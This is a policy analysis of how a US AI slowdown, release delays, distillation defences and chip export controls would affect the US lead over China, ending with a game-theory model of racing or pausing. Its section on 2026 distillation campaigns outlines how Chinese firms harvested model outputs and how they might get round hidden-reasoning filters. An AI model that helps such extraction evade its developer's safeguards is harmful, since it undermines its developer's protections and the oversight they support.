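IFP's figures allow a rough illustration of how much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down. The calculation adds the assumption that the lead from compute grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so every doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 13/4 = 3.25 months per doubling.

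Lead = 3.25 × log₂(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) − months gained by fast-following

The comparison with four times as many chips fits this assumption, since quadrupling Chinese compute is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

The formula depends only on the ratio of US to Chinese compute, so halving US compute shortens the lead by exactly as much as doubling Chinese compute. How much of the lead remains depends on how much fast-following recovers. The table shows one case in which fast-following always recovers 6.5 months, and another in which it always recovers half of the lead from compute, as it does now.

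| | Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone | Lead if fast-following stays at 6.5 months | Lead if it recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| US halves its compute | 8 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| China doubles its compute | 8 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Both | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
| US halves its compute, China loses half | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If Chinese companies gain a fixed 6.5 months from fast-following, halving US compute shortens the US lead by half. If that gain shrinks as the gap narrows, the same cut shortens the lead by only a quarter, or about 1.6 months. A shrinking gain is more realistic for distillation, because companies that have caught up have no better models to copy. But a fixed gain is the better assumption for any part of the 6.5 months that comes from Chinese efficiency. If Beren is right, the middle version is closer to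 the truth, and a slowdown would shorten the lead more.

The calculation also depends on how many months of lead each doubling of compute adds. In a separate report on automated AI research, IFP estimates that the US has about ten times China's compute and a lead of about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add roughly another seven. On the same logarithmic assumption, a tenfold advantage would give a 15-month lead without distillation, or about 4.5 months per doubling. Halving US compute would then cut the eight-month lead to about 3.5 months, if the effect of fast-following stayed the same. So the US would remain ahead after one halving with either set of figures, but might not after a second.

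A halving need not leave any chips idle. IFP points out that leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers. They could move some of that development compute to running existing models or to safety research.

Even fairly small chip sales to China during a slowdown would greatly reduce the US lead. In this example, China has a sixteenth of US compute, so extra chips equal to only about 6% of the US total would double its compute. That would reduce the lead as much as the US giving up half of its own compute. If US companies halved their compute and one eighth of the chips they gave up went to China, the sale would reduce the lead by as much again as the slowdown. In the fixed version, the lead would be gone. Chip companies would also have a stronger motive to press for such sales if their American customers bought less.

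If the US halved China's compute along with its own, the US lead would stay the same. This is the clearest way chip controls could keep a slowdown from shrinking the lead. Closing off remote access might achieve part of the cut to China's compute quickly, since rented chips are already China's largest source of American computing power, according to 80,000 Hours.

The table assumes a single cut, after which compute grows at the same rate in both countries. If a ceiling instead stopped US compute from growing while Chinese compute doubled every year, the US would lose another 3.25 months of lead each year in the fixed version and have none left after two years. In the shrinking version, the lead would last four years. A ceiling that rose over time would therefore make it much easier to keep a lead.

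### Why a release delay costs less

ChinaTalk expects compute limits to erase a good part of the US lead, but not all of it. It expects release delays to preserve or even lengthen the lead, because they deprive Chinese companies of new models to copy.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it immediately, and a Chinese company matches it 6.5 months later, in mid-July. Now suppose the American company keeps the model private until July. If the Chinese company depends entirely on copying, it matches the model the following mid-January, and the true lead, measured from the day each model is finished, grows to 12.5 months. If it doesn't depend on copying at all, it still matches the model in mid-July, and the lead stays at 6.5 months. The lead doesn't shrink in either case, because American development didn't slow down.

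In the second case, Chinese models would appear to the public to be about two weeks behind the best American models on sale. People might well conclude that China had caught up, even though American companies would have better models they hadn't released. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that such perceptions influence American policy more than benchmarks do. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

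ChinaTalk expects that a delay would also cost American companies some revenue, but not all of it would go to Chinese competitors. If the loss were large enough to reduce their spending on chips, a long delay would start to affect development.

Combining the two policies could work better than either alone. In the worked example, halving US compute while ending fast-following would leave a lead of 9.75 months, longer than today's. Cutting the value of fast-following from 6.5 months to 3.25 would be enough to offset the halving of compute. A release delay can't achieve all of that by itself, because it doesn't prevent people from stealing files or researchers from sharing what they know.

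### The distillation campaigns of 2026

American companies can also try to stop the copying directly, and in 2026 they began to publish figures on how much of it they had found. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic's February report identified three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, that had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself over many steps. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns and, like Anthropic, considered them a breach of their terms of service.

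The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies, the Hindustan Times reports. Alibaba was responsible for over 151 million of them, mainly to collect examples of software engineering and other long tasks. The increase since February may reflect better detection as well as more copying. Message counts are also a poor measure of how much a developer gained. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a developer can aim its questions at the specific skills it wants, so a small campaign can still be valuable.

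Anthropic and OpenAI responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. They also check the reasoning that customers send back through their systems. Anthropic now charges for requests even when the model detects attempted distillation and refuses to answer, which makes failed attempts expensive. It reported early evidence that distillers were collecting 90–99% less data, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI said its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes how the companies have also begun to share information about the campaigns, and how the White House issued a memorandum on the problem in April.

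Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on this reconstructed reasoning greatly improved other models. Hiding the reasoning protects coding ability least, because many of the model's actions happen on the customer's own computer. A Chinese developer can record those actions, test the code, and train on what works.

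So a 90% fall in harvested data doesn't make distillation 90% less valuable. ByteDance provides some evidence of how much giving it up would set a company back. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models, and admitted that this was making it fall behind. He argued that copying would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake the leaders, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information, a technology news site, reported that he also wanted to avoid angering the White House.

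If the defences against fast-following work, they will lengthen the US lead, but a slowdown will also take more months off it. While fast-following lets Chinese companies make up half of the lead from compute, halving US compute shortens the lead by 1.6 months, because Chinese companies also lose some of their best material. With no fast-following, the lead is 13 months and the same halving shortens it by 3.25, because Chinese companies no longer slow down when American ones do. The Hindustan Times makes a similar point when it suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting off their rivals. A Chinese company that has to reach the frontier on its own could eventually pass a slower American one.

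### What could make the lead disappear

Four developments could overturn the conclusion that the US would stay ahead: greater Chinese efficiency, theft, more Chinese chips, and AI that does its own research.

Chinese companies might learn to do much more with each chip. They have already made important efficiency improvements, but ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to discover such improvements faster. American developers can also adopt what Chinese developers publish. To erase a lead of 6.5 months in the worked example, Chinese companies would need a fourfold efficiency gain relative to American ones, and would need to keep the methods to themselves. If the US had already halved its compute, a twofold gain would be enough in the fixed version.

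Qian examines several other advantages people expect China to use during a slowdown and finds them weak. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity doesn't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Its advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content and companies in both countries train on largely the same internet.

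China could make better use of its chips by pooling them in one project. In an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one Chinese national project uses 10% of the world's AI compute while the largest American project uses 15–20%. The American project would then have at most twice as much compute, which in the worked example gives a lead of no more than 3.25 months before any copying. The scenario assumed that China had 15% of the world's compute, far more than a ratio of 16 to 1 allows. But it shows that comparing national totals can overstate the US lead when several American companies divide the US compute.

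Theft of model weights is a more immediate danger, since it would erase the lead at once, and IFP believes well-resourced states can already do this. The lead would then start to grow again, because the thief would still have fewer chips for building the next model. But it would grow more slowly if the US was holding back its own development, so a stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer. A slowdown therefore makes security more important, and some of the time it gains would have to go to protecting weights.

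More Chinese-made chips would reduce the US lead gradually. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, which leaves a third for other sources. Doubling that third would raise the total by a third and shorten the US lead by about 1.3 months. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was improving but still faced major bottlenecks. Khan's think tank projects that if exports of chipmaking tools stopped now, China would make about 1% as many AI chips as the US by the mid-2030s. On those estimates, Chinese-made chips are unlikely to eliminate the lead during a slowdown of a year or two.

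Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case, because in the formula, a doubling of compute is always worth the same number of months. Once AI systems do most of the research, a small lead could grow, because better systems would do better research. That could help the US, which has far more compute to run such systems. Researchers at Chinese companies also suspect that automated research will need sophisticated infrastructure that a company relying on distillation won't have.

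The US lead may be shortest in agentic coding, where it would matter most because automated AI research is largely software work. ChinaTalk thinks agentic coding is both the skill that Chinese companies have copied most and the one in which they are closest to the US. A lead of seven months across dozens of tests could be only a few months in coding. If the US limited automated research and China did not, Chinese companies might automate their research first, and their gains would then compound. It isn't clear how close either country is to automating AI research. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show faster progress since Mythos, while Epoch had found no general acceleration by August 2026. Until the evidence is better, the US would need a larger lead to limit automated research than to cut compute, unless China accepted the same limit.

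## US policy since 2025: chip sales, three bills and no slowdown

In the worked example, selling China a fairly small number of chips could reduce the US lead as much as halving US compute would. Since January 2025, the government has approved large chip sales to China, though few of the chips have arrived. It has done nothing to slow American developers. Congress is now close to restricting the sales by law, also without requiring developers to slow down.

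### The worldwide framework and its withdrawal

The Biden administration published its framework for worldwide chip exports a week before President Trump took office. The framework exempted 18 allies and gave most other countries a default allocation. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts that allocation at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US rules' measure of computing power. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

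The Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the framework in May 2025, the month companies had to start complying. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the bureau, later told Congress that the framework would have stymied AI around the world and wasn't worth replacing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

Dropping the framework appears to have accidentally opened a loophole, which David Feith (2026) described in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Earlier rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through their foreign subsidiaries, but the Biden administration had made those restrictions part of the framework. Once the bureau stopped enforcing it, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips,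 which Trump had repeatedly said China could not have. The bureau clarified on May 31, 2026 that such sales need a licence. In July, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, complained that the bureau's guidance let Chinese companies keep any Blackwells they already had. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves.

### The H20 as a bargaining chip

The government changed course on the H20 within three months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, because the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement was to last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia said it expected the requirement to cost up to $5.5 billion. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, faced the same requirement for its MI308.

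In July, officials assured Nvidia and AMD that they would get their licences. Trump's negotiators had insisted during trade talks with China that the H20 was not up for discussion. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", in an interview quoted in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025). The US wanted rare-earth minerals in return. The administration presumably doesn't think the US lead depends on this control, since it was willing to trade it for minerals.

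Sales were delayed even after they were permitted. By August the bureau had its worst licence backlog in more than 30 years, which held up hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up*.

### The H200 and its conditions

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, and that AMD could sell its comparable MI325X. The US government would take a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Officials had normally refused licences for such chips. They would now consider each application individually, under these main conditions:

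- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and is already on sale in the US.
- Exports do not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the model to China stay at or below 50% of shipments to users in the US.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the sale complies with existing bans on military use.
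- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chip's performance.

These conditions protect American buyers better than they protect the American lead. The cap would let China receive one H200 for every two that stay in the US. IFP estimates that the top US companies now have 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. Sales up to the cap would lower that ratio, though not to two to one, because American companies can also buy newer chips. Kessler justified the change in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

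### Large approvals, few deliveries

In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told a House committee that, as far as he knew, the department had not approved any H200 sales. Kessler then pressed his staff to speed up licensing, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

By May 11 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures in November. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive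 AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD could also each sell about 75,000 to ByteDance. The figure recurs so often that it looks like a limit on each supplier's sales to each buyer. For comparison, the largest AI data centre in March 2025 held just over 200,000 chips.

None of these chips had shipped by May. On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He also called the exports "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*) but gave no number in public. In November, Nvidia described its H200 sales as "limited shipments" and said it had stopped them, despite having licences for more.

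The approvals would have mattered a great deal if the chips had arrived. An Epoch AI estimate that Feith cites implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 880,000 more chips would have raised the total by over 40%, cutting the US lead by nearly two months in the worked example. The full 3.4 million would have almost tripled the total. A few thousand would have made almost no difference.

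Chinese buyers held back mainly because their government told them to. After Trump's announcement, Beijing called its largest technology companies to an emergency meeting and a month later told them to pause their purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. Beijing then limited H200 purchases to "special circumstances", apparently meaning university laboratories. It wanted companies to buy Chinese chips to help the domestic industry grow, although China's AI developers needed better chips. The American conditions also made large orders difficult.

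Feith suggests that H200 deliveries may also have been low because some buyers were holding out for Blackwells and others already had better chips through smuggling, rentals and purchases abroad. If so, the small number of deliveries is a poor measure of how much American compute China was getting.

It also leaves out cheaper, less advanced chips, from which Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

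### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has almost certainly brought China far more compute than the H200 licences. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000. The median would be a third of China's total compute. If China's other compute stays the same, smuggled chips would make up about 18% of the total at the low estimate and about 55% at the high one. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a fairly serious gap in the controls to China's main source of chips.

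Court cases show that smuggling happens on a large scale but don't narrow the range much. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith says it would be the largest export-control case in US history. At the prices Allen gave, $25,000 to $60,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 40,000 to 100,000 chips, or fewer if it also covers the rest of each server. Even this case would account for only a small part of Epoch's median.

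Enforcement did not keep up. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks said the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported that officials had held off adding more than 100 companies they regarded as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### Rented chips

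Rentals are harder to count. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres built to provide computing to China. Import figures can't show how much of each data centre Chinese customers use, or how many chips smugglers later move across the border. 80,000 Hours regards rentals as China's largest source of American computing power, but that ranking is uncertain because estimates of smuggling alone vary more than fivefold.

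Chinese companies could rent these chips because US rules covered the chips themselves but did not clearly cover renting access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On November 16, 2026, the bureau released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. Unusually, the bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, a sign of disagreement within the government.

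Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than 0.4% of the computing power of the largest data centre in early 2025. A Chinese company could perhaps use many separate data centres and stay below the limit at each, but that would help it more with inference than with a large training run, in which the chips have to work together.

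The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of smuggling. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. American companies that report their shipments are exempt in the first five countries. The rule formally abolishes the Biden framework, including its controls on the export of model weights.

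It is too early to know how much compute the rule will take away from Chinese developers. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and officials will decide each case individually. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, and a developer might try to disguise other work as exempt. The rule may also face a legal challenge. The bureau maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority.

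### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may supply that authority through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Lawmakers have attached three bills to it, each aimed at a different way China gets chips.

| Bill | What it would do | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, give Congress more oversight of licences and restrict remote access | Direct sales and rentals |
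| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of essential chipmaking equipment to China by American and allied companies | China's own chip production |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take the most control over chip policy away from the president. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version 42 to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, Roll Call (2026) reports. That version would have let Congress block chip sales and banned Blackwell sales for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Eastland says the ban in the later text lasts at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe it as permanent.

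The ban's length matters for a slowdown because an 18-month ban starting in December 2026 could end in mid-2028, in the middle of the 2026 to 2030 period that Amodei considers critical. The ban would initially change little, because Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China. It would still be useful because neither he nor his successor could reverse that policy in a trade deal while the ban lasted. H200 sales could continue case by case.

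The Chip Security Act depends on chip tracking, which an industry group that includes Nvidia had called untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia announced on November 30 that some cloud companies outside the US would have to use its software for locating chips.

The MATCH Act would take longer to have an effect, because it limits the chips China could make in the future. Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue. The US would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply its own rules to their companies. Those governments have a lot to lose by agreeing, since ASML expects to make about 20% of its 2026 revenue in China. Lawmakers softened a provision that would have banned companies from maintaining restricted machines already in China, and companies would now need US permission to do so.

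The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November the Senate's version included all three bills. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not yet passed that package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The White House could still ask for changes. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful lobbying to remove a weaker measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

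### The case for controls without a slowdown

None of this comes with a limit on American AI development. Trump opposes such a limit, and his administration has handled chip exports separately, through licences and trade talks.

Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues more fully for separating chip controls from domestic regulation. He wants strict controls and light regulation at home. He considers these consistent because free enterprise has never required a country to arm its adversaries, and he says Americans would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. He considers compute the decisive US advantage, and cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the US in 2026. He argues that loosening the controls would help China build its own industry.

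The two positions are consistent, but Feith's argument covers only the danger from China. He calls Anthropic's Mythos a warning of how powerful AI-enabled cyberattacks may become, and concludes that China should not get the chips to build something similar. Amodei considers the same kind of capability a reason for American companies to slow down as well. Chip controls do nothing about an accident at an American company, so anyone who thinks such accidents are likely needs a domestic policy too.

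### Nvidia's case against controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called chip controls a "failure" that helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* reports that Huang wants American technology to be the global standard, as the dollar is for money, and that he argues the US can't lead in AI unless it sells that technology everywhere. In this view, controls push China to develop alternatives.

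Huang's reasoning would also count against a slowdown. If leadership comes from getting the whole world to use American technology, building less of it gives rivals a chance to replace it. Nvidia has a financial interest in both conclusions, since it sells fewer chips if Washington restricts exports or if American developers accept a cap on compute.

The H200 episode counts against this argument. The US offered China a much better chip than any China could make in quantity, and Beijing told its companies not to buy it, partly to protect domestic manufacturers. Cheaper or more plentiful American chips might not have kept China dependent on Nvidia. Huang could reply that Beijing is cautious only because Washington has cut it off before. That may be partly true, but then lifting the controls now would not undo the damage he attributes to them.

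### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the politics of chips changed quickly. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for diverting chips to China, to the Entity List.

Both House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat likely to replace him in January, supported putting chip restrictions in the defence bill. The administration helped with the wording of some provisions but had not endorsed the bills by November 11, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

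Support for slowing down has not grown nearly as much. Lau and colleagues report that a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House wants to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require companies to disclose their use of recursive self-improvement and submit to audits. The government would then know how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. Any speed limit would require that information, but the bill would not set a limit.

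The government has loosened chip controls without slowing frontier AI development, and Congress may now tighten them, also without a slowdown. The Commerce Department can approve an export by issuing a licence, but a binding limit on every American developer would probably need a new law. Lawmakers who oppose a slowdown can still make one easier for a later Congress by keeping chips out of China. Approving sales makes a later slowdown harder only if China receives many chips, and it did not receive many H200s.

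## What a formal model of a two-country race says about chip denial

Losing access to chips could change how hard the Chinese government chooses to push AI development, though the estimates of the US lead so far mostly take China's pace as given. The government might give up a race it can't win, or cut corners to make up for the missing chips. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when a country would rather race and when it would rather pause. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium or at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

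The paper never mentions chips or export controls. But its model includes each country's chance of winning the race, and chip controls are an attempt to lower China's chance, so the equations can still show what denying chips would do.

### Two players and four parameters

In the model, two countries, a leader and a laggard, compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Each chooses once whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, with ruinous results for both countries, but there is no such risk if the winner paused. A pause is a temporary halt for safety, and a country that pauses can still win.

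Four numbers describe the situation:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far ahead the leader is, counting computing power, research progress and the size of its economy. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. At 0 the loser does just as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control (C) is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win. At C = 2 it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
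- Uncertainty (σ) covers whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The higher it is, the less the gap reveals about who will win.

If both countries choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard wins with probability 1 − P. A country that races against a pausing rival does as well as if the gap had moved by 0.15 in its favour. The payoffs are:

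| Result for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Wins after pausing | 1 |
| Wins after racing | 0.85 − 0.15C |
| Loses to a rival that paused | 1 − W |
| Loses to a rival that raced | 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C |

A country's expected payoff is the average of its winning and losing payoffs, weighted by its chances of each.

### How the four outcomes arise

Take a laggard whose rival has paused. Let q be its chance of winning if it races. Racing pays q(0.85 − 0.15C) + (1 − q)(1 − W), and pausing pays (1 − P) + P(1 − W). Setting the two equal and solving for C gives the cost of catastrophe at which the laggard will join the pause:

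C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

The same comparison for a leader whose rival is racing gives the cost at which it will pause anyway:

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Roussel and colleagues derive two more thresholds, one for a leader whose rival pauses and one for a laggard whose rival races. With their 15% risk, the two thresholds above are enough to determine the outcome, because the leader always needs less persuading than the laggard.

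| | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Leader races if the laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laggard pauses if the leader does** | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Both prefer a joint pause but fear betrayal ("Trust") |
| **Laggard races even if the leader pauses** | Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") | Both race ("Preemption") |

Trust has two stable outcomes because each country wants to do whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, describes this kind of game as a stag hunt. Two hunters would both rather catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to go after rabbits will go after rabbits too. Promises and inspections can help because neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. They don't help in Subversion, because the laggard prefers to race even when it knows the leader has paused.

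### Fewer chips or more fear

Subversion is the case that matters most for a US slowdown combined with chip controls. With W = 1, σ = 0.1, Δ = 0.2 and C = 2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the laggard's second.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
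| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing and the laggard by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up in the top right cell. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A win after racing is worth 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, so the laggard's expected payoff is 0.38 × 0.55 = 0.21.

Chip controls would widen the gap between the two countries. The next table shows the baseline and three variations, in which the gap doubles, the harm from a catastrophe doubles, or both double. The leading country pauses in all four cases.

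| | Laggard's payoff from racing | Laggard's payoff from pausing | Laggard's choice | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.2, C = 2 | 0.208 | 0.119 | Race | 5.7% |
| Δ = 0.4, C = 2 | 0.042 | 0.018 | Race | 1.1% |
| Δ = 0.2, C = 4 | 0.094 | 0.119 | Pause | 0 |
| Δ = 0.4, C = 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0180 | Race | 1.1% |

In the model, if the gap between the two countries doubles, the lagging country's chance of winning by racing falls from 38% to 8%, but it still races. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe instead makes it stop. When both are doubled, it narrowly prefers to race.

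The last result seems odd, but it follows from the laggard's threshold for pausing, which rises from a C of 3.56 at a gap of 0.2 to 4.09 at a gap of 0.4. A laggard that wins less often also causes a catastrophe less often, so a wider gap reduces both the danger and the reward of racing. Cutting corners also makes a bigger relative difference to a weaker country. It roughly triples the laggard's chance of winning at the smaller gap and quadruples it at the larger one. The threshold never exceeds 4.18 at any gap, so a laggard whose C is above that will always join a pause.

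The gap has more influence on the leader. If C stays at 2, the leader pauses alone once the gap exceeds about 0.17. Between 0.03 and 0.17 both countries race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. So controls that widened the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 would make the leader pause and cut the risk by more than half, while the laggard kept racing. That fits Amodei's argument that a lead makes a slowdown feasible. But when the gap is below 0.03, the countries are in the Trust game, where a joint pause is possible. Controls that widened the gap from there to only 0.1 would remove that possibility and leave both racing.

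### Is the newspaper's reading right?

In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha calls Amodei's September essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes China will not stop and relies on export controls to deny China an opening. He says that in the model, a laggard in this position stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

The example supports his main point and even suggests he understated it, since taking chips away raises the level of fear needed to stop the laggard. But it goes too far to call that point the model's own finding, because the preprint doesn't discuss chips and gives both countries the same cost, C. Roussel and colleagues leave to future work the case where the two countries have different beliefs about that cost. This case is easy to add because the laggard's threshold depends only on its own estimate. If the leader keeps C at 2 and the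 laggard raises its estimate to 4, the laggard stops.

More fear is only one way out of Subversion. In the example, the laggard also pauses if the winner's advantage falls below about 0.66 or uncertainty doubles to 0.2. Sharing the benefits of AI might therefore do as much as warning about its dangers. Sinha similarly says that American officials who claim the winner takes everything are setting W to its maximum, where agreement is hardest.

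On a smaller point, he wrongly calls the 15% risk a survey median. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure themselves after looking at several surveys, and they put the usual median for human extinction at around 5%.

The claim also leaves out that controls can reduce risk even if the laggard keeps racing. In the example, they cut the chance of catastrophe from 5.7% to 1.1%. That is a large benefit, but it depends on the assumption that the race ends when one country wins. If the loser carried on and built superintelligence a year later, much of the risk would return.

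*The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven), the team's plain-language essay about the preprint, argues that a moratorium can be in a country's self-interest under some conditions. It adds that current levels of investment suggest the major powers do not think those conditions hold yet.

### When a laggard gives up

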